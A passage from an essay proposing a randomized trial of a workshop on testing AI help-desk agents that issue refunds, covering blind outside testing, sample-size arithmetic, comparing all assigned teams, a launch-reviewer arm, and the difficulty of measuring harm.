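A vendor with a large partner network could get better evidence by randomly choosing which teams to train first. Suppose it has developed a one-day workshop on testing agents, and 180 teams at its partner firms are each about to build a help-desk agent that can issue refunds. The vendor randomly selects 90 teams to attend now, and the others attend after they launch their agents. It assigns whole teams rather than individual engineers because a trained engineer would pass the lessons on to colleagues. A partner network as large as Anthropic's could probably supply enough teams.

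Before each launch, outside testers run the same 200 cases on the version the team plans to release. The cases include dictated requests, payments to a stranger's account and second refunds for the same coat. The testers don't know which teams attended the workshop, and its designers never see the cases, so they can't teach to the test. The main outcome is the share of teams whose agent still has at least one serious fault, under a definition the researchers publish in advance. Unlike a quiz, this measures what a team did under its normal deadlines.

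If half of the untrained teams and 30% of the trained ones leave a serious fault, the number of teams needed in each group is about

(1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.5 × 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7) / 0.2² ≈ 90

The 1.96 corresponds to the usual 5% limit on false alarms, and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the difference. If training reduced the share of teams with a serious fault only from 50% to 40%, the trial would need about 385 teams per group. Detecting a 1.7-point effect, like the one in the phishing trial, would require more than 13,000 per group.

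The researchers should compare all 90 teams they assigned to the workshop with all 90 on the waiting list, including people who skipped the afternoon. If they counted only those who finished, they would again be unable to separate the workshop's effect from differences between people who choose to complete training and people who don't.

The same trial could test whether builders mainly lack knowledge or authority. In each group, half of the teams would also get a reviewer who can delay a launch by two weeks. If the reviewer reduces faults much more than the workshop does, companies should probably spend less on courses and give more people the power to delay launches. Testing whether training works better with a reviewer would take roughly four times as many teams as testing for an equally large effect of either one.

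Harm is harder to measure. The testers would have to warn every team about serious faults before launch, since nobody could justify letting an agent cheat customers for research. Those warnings would shrink any later difference between the groups. Serious incidents are also rare, so if training halved the yearly risk of one from 2% to 1%, the trial would need about 2,300 products in each group to detect the difference. Common harms are easier to count. Three months after launch, reviewers could recheck 200 random refusals from each agent to see how many of those customers should have got their money.

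A retailer with 40 engineers can't run a trial on this scale, but it can draw lots for who takes the course first. It could then give everyone a copy of the agent with three known faults and an afternoon to decide whether to launch it. This would give some idea of whether the course helps people find faults, but participants wouldn't feel the pressure to launch that comes from having already paid for advertising.
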